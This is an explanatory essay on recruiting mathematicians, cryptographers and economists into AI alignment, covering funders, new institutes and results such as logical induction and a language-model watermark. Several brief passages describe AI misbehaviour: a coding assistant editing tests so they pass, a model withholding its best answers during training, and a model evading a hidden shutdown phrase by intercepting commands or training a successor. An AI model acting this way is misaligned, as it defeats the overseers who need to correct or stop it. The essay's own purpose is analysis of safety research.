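# Is recruiting mainstream theorists a good use of AI alignment resources?

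## Who is being recruited, by whom and for what?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Machine learning researchers and a small community that formed around the problem have done most of this work. Since 2022, and on a much larger scale since 2025, governments, philanthropists and AI companies have also paid mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists, cryptographers and economists to work on alignment, many of them for the first time. People in the field disagree about whether this is a good use of its resources. Supporters expect the newcomers to bring rigour and ideas that AI companies do not pursue. Critics suspect that they will choose problems they know how to solve, whether or not those problems matter for safety.

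UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the goal as AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours" and that stay under human oversight and control. In a small failure, a coding assistant trained with rewards for programs that pass their tests might learn to edit the tests. A programmer who reads the code can catch that, but the problem is harder when a system's work is too long or too clever for any person to check.

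### Theorists, engineers and insiders

A mainstream theorist is a researcher with an established record in mathematics, theoretical computer science, statistics or economic theory who has not previously worked on alignment. (Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what can be computed, learned, verified or kept secret, and how much time, memory or other resources this takes.) A machine learning engineer builds and trains models and settles most questions by experiment, for example by changing the training data, training again and comparing the scores. A theorist instead writes down definitions and assumptions and proves what follows from them. The result holds for every system that meets the assumptions, including systems that nobody has built yet, but a real neural network may not meet them.

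The alignment community also trains its own researchers. MATS, a mentoring programme, places its fellows for an initial twelve weeks with mentors from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from independent safety groups. It has supported more than 630 researchers, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, and has reported that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Someone with that background knows the field's arguments about how AI could go wrong, and knows who has already tried what. A professor of complexity theory usually doesn't, but has spent a career turning vague questions into definitions and distinguishing proofs from arguments that only sound plausible.

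The label "mainstream" stops fitting recruits over time. Daniel Murfet, for example, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a small alignment group, and now recruits other people.

Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards for judging results. A young number theorist starts with conjectures that specialists agree are important, and has referees who can tell whether a proof is right. A theorist who joins alignment must first choose among rival accounts of the problem, and may then prove a theorem that half the field considers irrelevant.

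Safety-washing means presenting work or an organisation as reducing AI risk when it does little to reduce it. A company could do this by funding respectable theory for the sake of its reputation, and an academic could do it by relabelling an existing project to win a safety grant.

### The resources at stake

Money is the easiest resource to count. Three programmes alone (the Alignment Project, Resolution and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute) account for £27m and $170m. Part of the dollar sum is conditional, and much of the total goes to people who are not theorists.

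Mentors' time may be scarcer. Newcomers need someone who knows the field to explain which ideas have already failed and why a neat formulation misses the point, and the people who can do this would otherwise be doing research. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026, says the shortage of experienced researchers is one of the bottlenecks to spending safety money, and concedes that its own hiring may make the shortage worse.

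Resolution expects developers to withhold some frontier models (the most capable AI systems at any given time) from general release for long periods. It also expects that developers may refuse to share these models with outside groups that lack strong security. An outside theorist who wants to test an idea on the newest model, or use it as a research assistant, therefore needs a company's permission as well as a budget.

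The field's attention is harder to measure. It consists of the problems that funders name in their calls for proposals, supervisors give to students and people argue about at conferences. Recruiting a hundred complexity theorists would shift it toward complexity theory even if nobody intended that. Each of these resources has an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money, people or time.

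Recruitment takes four forms: grants for projects that researchers carry out at their own institutions, new institutes that hire staff, semesters for visitors, and jobs at AI companies.

### Project grants: the Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025 the UK government announced the Alignment Project, a fund run by UK AISI (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2025). The fund started with over £15m and offered researchers in any discipline grants of up to £1m, with up to £5m of Amazon Web Services cloud computing credits for experiments. Its early backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total rose to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI.

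UK AISI wanted research on how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even when the systems attempt them, and on how to design systems that do not attempt them. In *Our priority research areas*, it broke these two problems into questions for each academic discipline, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advised readers to skip to their own field. The intended reader was plainly a specialist who had not followed the alignment literature.

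UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers eleven areas, including information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. AISI said it had concentrated on areas it thinks the AI safety community currently underrates. The agenda also includes subjects closer to ordinary machine learning practice, such as benchmark design, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network) and AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Theorists therefore had an unusually good chance of getting money from the £27m fund, but it was not reserved for them.

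UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage:

- The proposal must be relevant, with a well-defined problem that bears on the fund's research priorities.
- It must be feasible within the stated time and budget.
- It must be innovative, going beyond incremental improvements to existing work.
- It must be actionable, with tangible outputs and a route by which other people could use them.
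- The team and the resources it asks for must be likely to deliver, which takes in expertise and track record.

None of the five criteria requires earlier work on alignment, and AISI invited people who were "just beginning to explore" the area. The last criterion favours a strong record, which a senior theorist has. The fourth is harder for theoretical work to meet, because a proof about an idealised learner can be a good result without having an obvious user.

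Applicants began with a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words to state the problem. AISI then paired each shortlisted team with a Research Sponsor, an expert who was to spend four weeks helping it refine the full proposal. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria. The terms are closer to a contract than to a traditional academic grant, because AISI pays monthly in arrears, against reports on agreed milestones, and reviews a final report to see whether the team met them.

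In February 2026, UK AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, roughly one application in thirteen. Each shortlisted proposal had a sponsor for four weeks, which comes to about 400 weeks of sponsorship, though sponsors may have given only a few hours a week. About two fifths of those weeks went to teams that were not funded.

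Some of the winners are mainstream theorists. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who work on mechanism design and information design, the mathematics of how rules, incentives and knowledge shape behaviour. With AISI's money they are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also studying "memory design", which makes use of engineers' ability to build an AI system to remember or forget on purpose, something economists cannot do with people.

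At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's internal numbers during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Their optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, and they want to learn whether this predictability lets them steer training toward aligned solutions. A third grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the Project's advisory board. LawZero is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio has worked on AI safety for years, so this grant did not recruit an outsider.

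In March 2026, UK AISI expected to reopen applications that summer, but it did not. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grant schemes. AISI gave no reason. Meanwhile, members of the team that ran the fund had begun leaving to start their own institute.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that backs speculative science, is running a smaller scheme alongside it, *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which funds fifteen projects of up to £500,000 each (ARIA). The projects range from formal verification of software to extracting the knowledge stored in a model.

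### New institutes: Resolution and RESI

In June 2026, the departing AISI staff joined with Timaeus to launch a nonprofit called Sequent. Its founders include Murfet and Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research and was AISI's chief scientist after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the nonprofit would be renamed Resolution, because a month-old formal verification company was already called Sequent.

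Their stated aim is "a priori confidence", which means justified confidence that a system will be safe, held before anyone trains or deploys it. They plan to pursue many methods at once, in the hope that partial successes fill each other's gaps, and don't claim to have any one method that will probably succeed. The candidate areas include scalable oversight (methods by which people, helped by AI, judge work they could not check unaided), game theory, and singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry to study how neural networks learn. The founders plan to give research directors wide freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire. They also want AI systems to do much of the mathematics and experimentation, which is one reason they need so much money for computing.

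In early July, Resolution announced a $160m grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), its sole funder for now. The two had first discussed the grant six weeks earlier. The base is $108m, a small part of which is for grants to outside researchers. The other $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the institute needs. Even the base is several times the size of the Alignment Project.

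Resolution intends to employ 40 to 80 people by mid-2028. It has published separate calls for theorists who accept the need to move fast and for empirical researchers and engineers who want more rigour. Pay is well above academic levels but does not match the equity offered by the leading AI companies. At launch, the founders said they had no plans to hire people who still needed much mentoring.

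It is unclear how many of these hires will be new to alignment. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, by Jeremy Gillen, lists five researchers as of early September: Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They work on agent foundations, the attempt to build a mathematical theory of minds and goal-directed behaviour, in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations. They are theorists from within the alignment community. The team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later, which would soften the position the founders took in June.

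Outsiders disagree about the institute's prospects. At a conference in August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky opened by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superintelligent systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

A second institute, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), draws much more directly on established academic theory. Two of its three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are leading cryptographers. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The third founder, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the nonprofit.

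RESI wants AI safety to work like security in modern cryptography, where designers define a property precisely and then build a mechanism that provably has it under explicit assumptions. Its planned output includes definitions of safety objectives, mechanisms with guarantees, and impossibility results, which prove that no system can meet a given set of requirements. It also plans to study composition, or whether a guarantee for one component still holds when engineers connect it to other models, tools and people. The founders haven't settled the topics of their working groups, but early candidates include verification, incentives and legal mechanisms. Researchers from mathematics, economics and law are to join computer scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a steady flow of visitors. The fundraising page *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)* names the Edward Charles Foundation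 as the institute's host and invites donations from the public.

### Visiting semesters: MAISI

Both institutes ask a theorist to change jobs, or at least to plan on a long stay. Many would rather look around first. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's six-week programme ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. In *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, the institute explained the programme's purpose by noting that many mathematicians want to contribute to AI safety "but lack a clear entry point into the subject". The organisers were Murfet, the statistician Susan Wei and the mathematician Geordie Williamson. A primary aim was to work out guiding questions, and one session was titled "Making sense of alignment agendas". Goldwasser lectured on cryptographic tools for building trust in machine learning, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, on interpretability. Other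 speakers presented mathematical models of ideal agents and the geometry of learning.

Mathematicians outside Sydney also want an entry point. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met in October 2026. They recommended that universities, companies and government agencies form lasting partnerships, guided by mathematicians, for purposes that include AI safety.

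The largest attempt to supply such a route is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). Coefficient Giving has provided an initial $10m. The institute hopes to develop methods for quantifying AI risks and to encourage ways of addressing them.

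MAISI's first full semester begins in January 2027. Jacob Tsimerman, its co-founder and scientific director, described the plan to Patchen Barss for Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Much of it resembles a university department, with learning seminars, research seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Tsimerman wants visitors to learn existing theories before pursuing their own ideas. Where peer review would be too slow, MAISI will publish results as lecture notes or blog posts. Tsimerman said the institute would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem before it opened.

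Visitors give up little by coming for a semester, because they keep their posts at home. But they may also return to those posts and stop working on safety, so MAISI's effect will depend on how many are still working on it a year later. The Alignment Research Center, a theory group in Berkeley, has long run a shorter program for graduate students and postdocs, who stay for about ten weeks.

### Jobs at AI companies

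Some theorists join AI companies directly. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin best known for his work on quantum computing, took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. He later returned to the university and looked for a way to continue with students. In 2025, he announced in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that Open Philanthropy had given him a "large grant", of unstated size, for a group of students and postdocs over several years. Their topics include interpretability, hidden backdoors in neural networks, and how models behave on inputs unlike their training data. He also wanted anyone in alignment to be able to bring the group problems in theoretical computer science. Some members work closely with the Alignment Research Center.

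Tsimerman's case drew far more notice. He is a professor at the University of Toronto who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026, partly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a problem on the border of geometry and number theory. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen 2026) reports that when asked after the ceremony what he would do next, he said he was starting a position at OpenAI. The worry behind the move dated back to at least 2025, when he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways AI could kill all or nearly all of humanity. He had also stopped accepting graduate students who were not engaging with AI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he is leaving the university, but Cohen and Hemmadi both describe the move as a leave.

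Tsimerman announced MAISI less than two months after winning the medal. It is unclear from reports of the launch whether he kept his position at OpenAI. He has since made the case for recruitment to a general audience. *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), published on 30 November, calls mathematics critical to a precise and reproducible understanding of a technology's foundations.

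## What are theorists supposed to add?

People who want to recruit theorists give four main reasons. Theorists might supply a kind of confidence that tests cannot. They might do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secret communication. There are a great many theorists. And they would try things that AI companies don't. These reasons should be judged separately, because someone who finds the comparison with cryptography far-fetched can still think that the field needs more people.

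### Confidence

The argument from confidence comes mainly from Resolution, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can observe how a system behaves in situations they control, such as training and evaluations.
2. Much of the danger lies in situations they cannot easily control, such as long, large-scale tasks out in the world.
3. Good behaviour in the controlled situations justifies confidence about the others only if somebody understands why it would carry over.
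4. The mainly reactive methods that AI companies use now do not supply that understanding.

Anyone who wants to be confident about alignment before training a superintelligent system needs a better explanation of why alignment generalises, and theorists might provide one.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. In 2023, ARIA gave the example of Go programs that were far stronger than any human but still had surprising weaknesses, which opponents could exploit with strategies built for the purpose. Strong results in ordinary games had not ruled these out. A language model may also recognise when it is being tested. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson pointed out that any model a reputable company releases will already have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and would never assist with a biological weapon. The important question is whether it will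 still act that way afterwards. In the 1980s, learning theorists explained why a system that does well on its training examples also does well on fresh examples of the same kind, but theorists have very few theorems about examples of a different kind.

The most ambitious way to fill this gap is to prove an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that a training method's chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level once resources such as data and training time are large enough. If n measures these resources and ε is the tolerable chance, the guarantee is that for every ε > 0 there is some N such that, whenever n ≥ N, the trained system behaves unsafely with probability at most ε. Nothing in this form limits the size of N, so the guarantee could be proved and still take effect only after more training than anyone could pay for.

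Researchers have proved results of this type for some simple learners. For example, a program can learn its way through a maze by keeping a separate score for each move at each junction. If it tries every move often enough, and adjusts its scores by suitably shrinking amounts, the scores converge to the correct values, because experience eventually corrects every one of them. A neural network has no separate entry for each situation. Training adjusts billions of shared numbers at once, so a correction in one place can change behaviour in another, and the network will later meet inputs that never came up in training. According to Resolution, no such guarantee exists for neural networks, or for any other learner powerful enough to plausibly reach human-level AI. Irving gave a more general reason in an interview summarised in Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model*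 (2026). Many idealised theorems concern exact Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs every hypothesis by the evidence. That takes far too much computation, and real training only roughly approximates it.

UK AISI described further obstacles in May 2025. Its alignment team was working mainly on debate, a scalable oversight method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. Researchers hope that honesty is the winning strategy. But in some versions of debate, an honest debater needs vastly more computation than a dishonest one, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Training would then not lead to honesty, however long it ran. A model might also hold back its best answers during training so that training never reinforces them.

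Even a successful proof would permit failures at a rate of ε. If ε is one in a million and a system makes a billion decisions, the proof allows about a thousand bad ones. Standard learning theory treats these as randomly distributed, but a system that could choose when to fail might do so when it would cause the most damage.

Resolution aims to prove guarantees under assumptions about the training process, rather than for real neural networks, and then to move actual training as close to those assumptions as it can, accepting that they may never strictly hold. A critic can reasonably object that when a theorem's assumptions are only nearly true, its conclusion may be nearly true or may fail completely, and the proof alone doesn't show which. The argument's premises also establish only that tests fall short, not that theory does any better.

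The best reply is the fairly modest claim that a proof identifies the assumptions that matter, so experimenters know what to measure. For example, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that one theorem about debate requires a debater that can estimate probabilities accurately, and experimenters can test whether a given model does that. UK AISI therefore treats an asymptotic guarantee as one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, alongside evidence from the model's behaviour and its internals. This also partly answers Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that no single brilliant insight will solve the problem and that safety will need many imperfect layers of defence. Theory could be one of those layers. But if this is what theorists add, they are worth much more when they work with experimenters.

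### The cryptography precedent

The founders of RESI cite cryptography as a field where theory replaced trial and error. Early cipher designers would patch a cipher after somebody broke it, and then somebody would break the patch. Researchers escaped this cycle once they began to define security precisely. RESI notes that their inventions, which include public-key encryption and digital signatures, have withstood decades of attack and enormous growth in computing power. It sees the same pattern in aviation, where engineers relied on repeated test flights and fixes until they could model phenomena such as turbulence well enough to design for them.

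In the early 1980s, for example, Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined secrecy using a game. An attacker picks two messages, the system encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker sees the result and guesses which message it was. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can beat one half by more than a negligible margin. Because the definition doesn't specify a method of attack, it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. The cryptographer then proves that anyone who could win noticeably more than half the time could also solve a well-studied problem that mathematicians believe to be hard.

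AI safety looks rather like cryptography before that change. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares current defences with early computer security and argues that attackers can easily sidestep each new one because the designers did not build for security from the start. According to Rosa Del Mar's summary, UK AISI has eventually found jailbreaks, or ways past the safety rules, for every model whose safeguards it tested, though well-defended subjects take more effort. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) proposes adapting cryptography's security games, with formal adversaries and proofs, as a basis for deciding what an AI agent may access.

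But a cryptographer designs the cipher she reasons about. She chooses every step and can state exactly what would count as breaking it. AI developers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, and training then sets billions of numbers that no person picked. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don’t understand how neural networks work". *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, collects this admission and similar ones from the heads of three leading AI companies.

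Harm also has no equivalent of the coin-toss game. The same answer about chemistry can help a student or a poisoner. Aaronson raises this difficulty about theorems on how a weak checker can verify the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover. The theorems apply only once somebody has written the claim in mathematical form, and he suspects that doing this for "this AI will be nice" is about 90 per cent of the problem. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* frames safety and security in terms of helpfulness and harmlessness, which themselves need defining.

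The security expert Bruce Schneier has a different doubt, about how much even correct mathematics can secure. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) writes that cryptography inherently favors the defender, because adding one bit to a key takes the defender almost no extra work but doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. The rest of computer security has no such advantage, and attackers and defenders constantly overtake each other. A sound cipher still has to run in buggy software, on a network, with people operating it, so he considers cryptography necessary for security but far from sufficient.

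Schneier is discussing computer networks, but alignment also needs the defender to have an advantage, and nobody has established that there is one. Debate is partly an attempt to find it. Its designers hope that lies are easier to expose than to tell, but the obfuscated arguments problem means that in some games the dishonest debater has the advantage.

RESI replies that progress does not depend on one all-or-nothing breakthrough. Engineers can use a good definition to decide what to test for, and an impossibility result can stop people spending years on a scheme that cannot work. Partial mechanisms help too. Proofs can apply to the training protocol and the software around a network, which developers design even though they may not design what goes on inside it. ARIA conceded in 2023 that formally verifying a fully general AI system may be impossible. Its subsequent programme, *Safeguarded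 AI*, now builds tools that AI agents can use to model and verify critical software and physical systems. Verified software would leave a misaligned system fewer weaknesses to exploit, but would not make the system itself better aligned.

This reply is partly convincing, but the precedent is weaker evidence than it looks. Cryptography was picked in hindsight because it succeeded, and nobody cites the fields where clever people looked for the right definition and never found it, so we can't infer from it how often the approach works. RESI's answer to whether it can work in time begins "It has to be", which only states a need. RESI also argues that foundational fields can move quickly once the right people converge on the right questions, but this assumes that those questions have already been identified.

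### Scale

A simpler argument is that there are far more theorists outside alignment than inside it. In 2025 perhaps 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and the small groups devoted mainly to theory had a few dozen members in total. American universities award roughly 2,000 doctorates in mathematics and statistics every year, and that figure excludes theoretical computer scientists, economists and the rest of the world. If one in a hundred of those graduates moved into alignment, a single year's class would add about 20 people, which would noticeably enlarge the theory community.

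Recruiting more theorists helps only if the work can be divided among them, and UK AISI thinks it can. Its plan is to sketch a safety case for a promising method, find the gaps in the argument, and turn as many as possible into well-defined problems in existing fields. A complexity theorist can then work on one of these problems without first mastering all of alignment. In May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team estimated that the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on them, and said that most of these problems did not depend on progress elsewhere.

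Many of these theorists are also available. The forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes senior researchers who fear that their life's work no longer matters and ask what they should do now. Its author had no good answer for them. The post also says that some leading mathematicians were joining OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If people like these don't work on alignment, they may well take jobs making AI more capable.

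However, good problems may be scarcer than people, in which case a large pool of recruits would not be much use. UK AISI admitted that many of the open problems on its own list were not yet concrete enough to work on. Aaronson, who already had money and students, said that finding good problems was the central difficulty he had faced in alignment research. These accounts are hard to reconcile with a tenfold shortage of theorists.

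This may be partly because the two are counting different things. A question about debate can be well defined and still be worth little if debate turns out not to work, and much of UK AISI's supply of questions came from debate. One reader who commented on the team's post, though, did not expect debate to succeed but thought many of the subproblems would be useful anyway. Someone still has to find the gap in the argument, state it precisely and check that filling it would matter. A person who can do that might keep a dozen newcomers busy, but without such people, a dozen more newcomers would mostly add to the number waiting for advice.

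### Variety

Resolution also argues that most safety research at AI companies has collapsed into "too few total bets", nearly all of them empirical. It attributes this to the pull of urgent work on current models, which it argues would be hard to escape even for someone promised the freedom to do something else.

Safeguards that resemble each other may fail together. Suppose a developer has five safeguards, each with a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous plan. All five would miss it once in 100,000 cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they all failed for the same reason. According to Rosa Del Mar, Irving thinks that many current measures could have the same underlying flaw, and that training away the visible bad behaviour may leave the remaining problems more alike. If so, a safeguard based on a different kind of reasoning would be valuable even if it were no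 more reliable than the others.

Some evidence suggests that formal approaches are neglected. ARIA found in 2023 that fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods. That figure covers AI research in general, though, and is three years old.

But companies are only part of the field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* maps about 115 organisations, some of them funders and policy institutes rather than research groups, and 17 directions of work, including agent foundations and value learning. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* suggests that the real problem is uneven coverage. It connects 24 research agendas with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six with the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist being shut down. To fix that, a funder would have to hire people specifically for the neglected problem, rather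 than theorists in general.

Resolution could answer that variety among small groups does little good unless their ideas reach the models that companies train. It says that none of the existing theory nonprofits has yet changed how anyone builds deep learning systems at the frontier. That is a fair answer, but the new recruits will face the same barrier. They may also be less varied than they look, since Coefficient Giving funds Resolution, MAISI and Aaronson's group, and former UK AISI staff helped found Resolution. If a handful of people choose the problems, a hundred theorists may pursue much the same approach.

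### What can a proof correct?

All four arguments assume that theorists in alignment can make real progress and can tell when they have. Aaronson (2023) says in *Reform AI Alignment* that science generally needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, because a researcher needs "something external to yourself that can tell you when you’re wrong". In an interview with Daniel Filan, he said that quantum computing went for decades without large experiments but had a precise theory of what a quantum computer would be, while deep learning had almost no theory but enormous quantities of data. String theory has lacked both, he said, and its practitioners have made what progress they have partly by breaking off small pieces that they can define exactly.

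In Aaronson's view, alignment had neither data nor theory for decades, and became workable when language models arrived and researchers could experiment on them. This weakens the test as an argument for recruiting theorists, because data rescued the field. In *OpenAI!*, written when he joined the company in 2022, Aaronson asked what computational complexity could contribute to alignment and said that he didn't know. Three years later he still had no systematic answer, only a collection of problems where he thought theory had helped or might help.

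Some of those problems pass his test easily. One, from Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, concerns a network that reads 2n bits and outputs n numbers, where the dangerous output is the one in which every number is negative. In a suitably random network, each number is about as likely to be negative as positive, so any given input has roughly a 1/2ⁿ chance of producing the dangerous output. There are 2²ⁿ possible inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them should produce it, or about a million when n is 20. If a network never produces it, that would be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless something in the network's weights explains why.

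Christiano conjectured that such networks always have some quickly checkable evidence that distinguishes them from random ones with high confidence. Aaronson doubts it, and suspects that a network could be safe in this sense for a reason that nobody could ever extract. But the question has an answer, and a proof or a counterexample would settle their disagreement. The answer also matters for interpretability, because if the conjecture is false, some networks are safe but cannot be shown to be.

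Other questions need a definition before anyone can prove anything. UK AISI wants a formal notion of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that a debate can still return a model's sincere best guess when nobody can find the right answer. It also wants to know when two pieces of evidence are independent, because an AI system might offer a judge ten arguments that all rest on one mistake. Even at this stage, theorists can expose definitions that miss the point. Aaronson gives the example of a secret shutdown phrase, hidden in a model's weights so well that the model itself could not find it. The model could still evade shutdown by wrapping itself in code that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command, or by training a successor that lacks the phrase. The phrase would have to be unremovable as well as undetectable, and Aaronson left the meaning of "unremovable" as an open problem.

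A proof can't establish that its assumptions are true of people and machines. For example, UK AISI is studying debate protocols that tolerate a judge who is wrong about a small, unknown share of questions. A theorist can prove that a protocol works with such a judge, but it takes experiments to find out whether the share that human judges get wrong is small. UK AISI already expects human biases to be strongly correlated across judges.

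## What have recruited theorists produced so far?

Small numbers of mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists have worked on alignment since about 2012. Only some of their work comes from people who were established theorists when they entered the field. Much of the rest comes from researchers with theoretical training who had already spent years thinking about AI risk, so their successes are weaker evidence of what a newly recruited professor would achieve.

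### MIRI's workshops and logical induction

In November 2012 the Singularity Institute, which soon renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), held a week-long workshop on logic and probability. It then held several more for mathematicians and computer scientists, many of them graduate students. At the end of 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI published a technical agenda listing problems that they thought mathematicians could start on before anyone knew what advanced AI would look like.

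One of these problems was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Anyone certain of the rules of arithmetic should therefore be certain of every digit of π, including digits no computer will ever reach. A reasoner with limited time needs sensible degrees of confidence in statements it hasn't yet been able to prove or disprove, and a way to improve them by thinking longer. MIRI cared about this because an AI system reasoning about its own program, or a successor's, would have the same need.

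In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published a solution called logical induction. It works like a betting market. Every mathematical statement has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and a share pays out 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, so their running time grows at a manageable rate. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price stayed at 0.3 for statements of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7", and only one in ten proved true. A simple program could make unlimited profits by selling those shares, so the price has to fall to about 0.1.

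Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computable procedure meets this criterion, and that the criterion implies many other desirable properties. For example, the prices settle over time and become consistent with each other. The theorem needs few assumptions, but most of its guarantees concern the long run. The procedure is also far too slow to use on anything of practical interest, and no AI company builds its models this way.

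MIRI eventually gave up on the programme as a way to avert disaster. In January 2024 it announced that alignment research, including its own, was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would focus on policy and public communication. Its agent foundations team left that year, and several former members, including Garrabrant, are now at Resolution. Aaronson, who had followed MIRI from outside since its early years, told Filan that he had not seen clear progress there, and noted that many leaders of the field said the same about themselves.

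MIRI's verdict was about the programme's usefulness and the time available, and it might have been different if AI had advanced more slowly. Logical induction is still a correct and admired answer to a real question. The verdict is also weak evidence about established theorists, because MIRI mostly attracted people at the start of their careers. Garrabrant, for example, had only recently finished a doctorate in mathematics.

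### A watermark for language models

Aaronson's best-known result in AI safety dates from the start of his leave at OpenAI in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He wanted to make a language model's text recognisable without making it worse.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate for the next token a probability p, and a sampler then picks one at random. Aaronson left the probabilities alone and replaced the randomness. In his scheme, a pseudorandom function takes a secret key and the preceding few tokens, and returns a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random. The sampler picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p). With three candidates, it might go like this:

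| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The second candidate wins, although the model gave the first a higher probability. Over many draws, however, each candidate wins exactly as often as the probability the model gave it. For a candidate with probability p, the density of its value at x is p·x^(p−1), and the chance that all its rivals fall below x is x^(1−p). The product of these is p for every x between 0 and 1, so the candidate's total chance of winning is also p.

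Someone with the key can recompute r for every token in a document, without the model or the original prompt, and give each token a score of ln(1/(1−r)). In ordinary text, the r values are unrelated to the author's choices, so the average score is 1. Watermarking makes tokens with a high r more likely to be chosen, which raises the average. The winning token above scores ln(10), or about 2.3. If every token came from a choice with the same three probabilities, the average would be about 1.8, and a hundred watermarked tokens would score nearly 180, compared with about 100, give or take 10, for ordinary text.

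The scheme assumes that the pseudorandom function is secure, which cryptographers know how to achieve, and that the model has more than one acceptable next token to choose from, because otherwise it can't embed a signal. It also assumes that nobody rewrites the text. A student can defeat it by asking for an essay in French and running the answer through a translation program.

OpenAI never deployed the watermark. According to Aaronson, one of its worries was that customers would dislike the idea and move to a competitor. Google DeepMind put an extremely similar method into Gemini as part of SynthID, though in late 2025 Aaronson complained that it restricted access to the detection tool too tightly. This is the clearest case in the record of an outside theorist taking up a safety problem, solving a well-defined version of it within months and seeing a similar solution used in a mass-market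 product. Some alignment researchers have told Aaronson that catching cheats is not what they were worried about.

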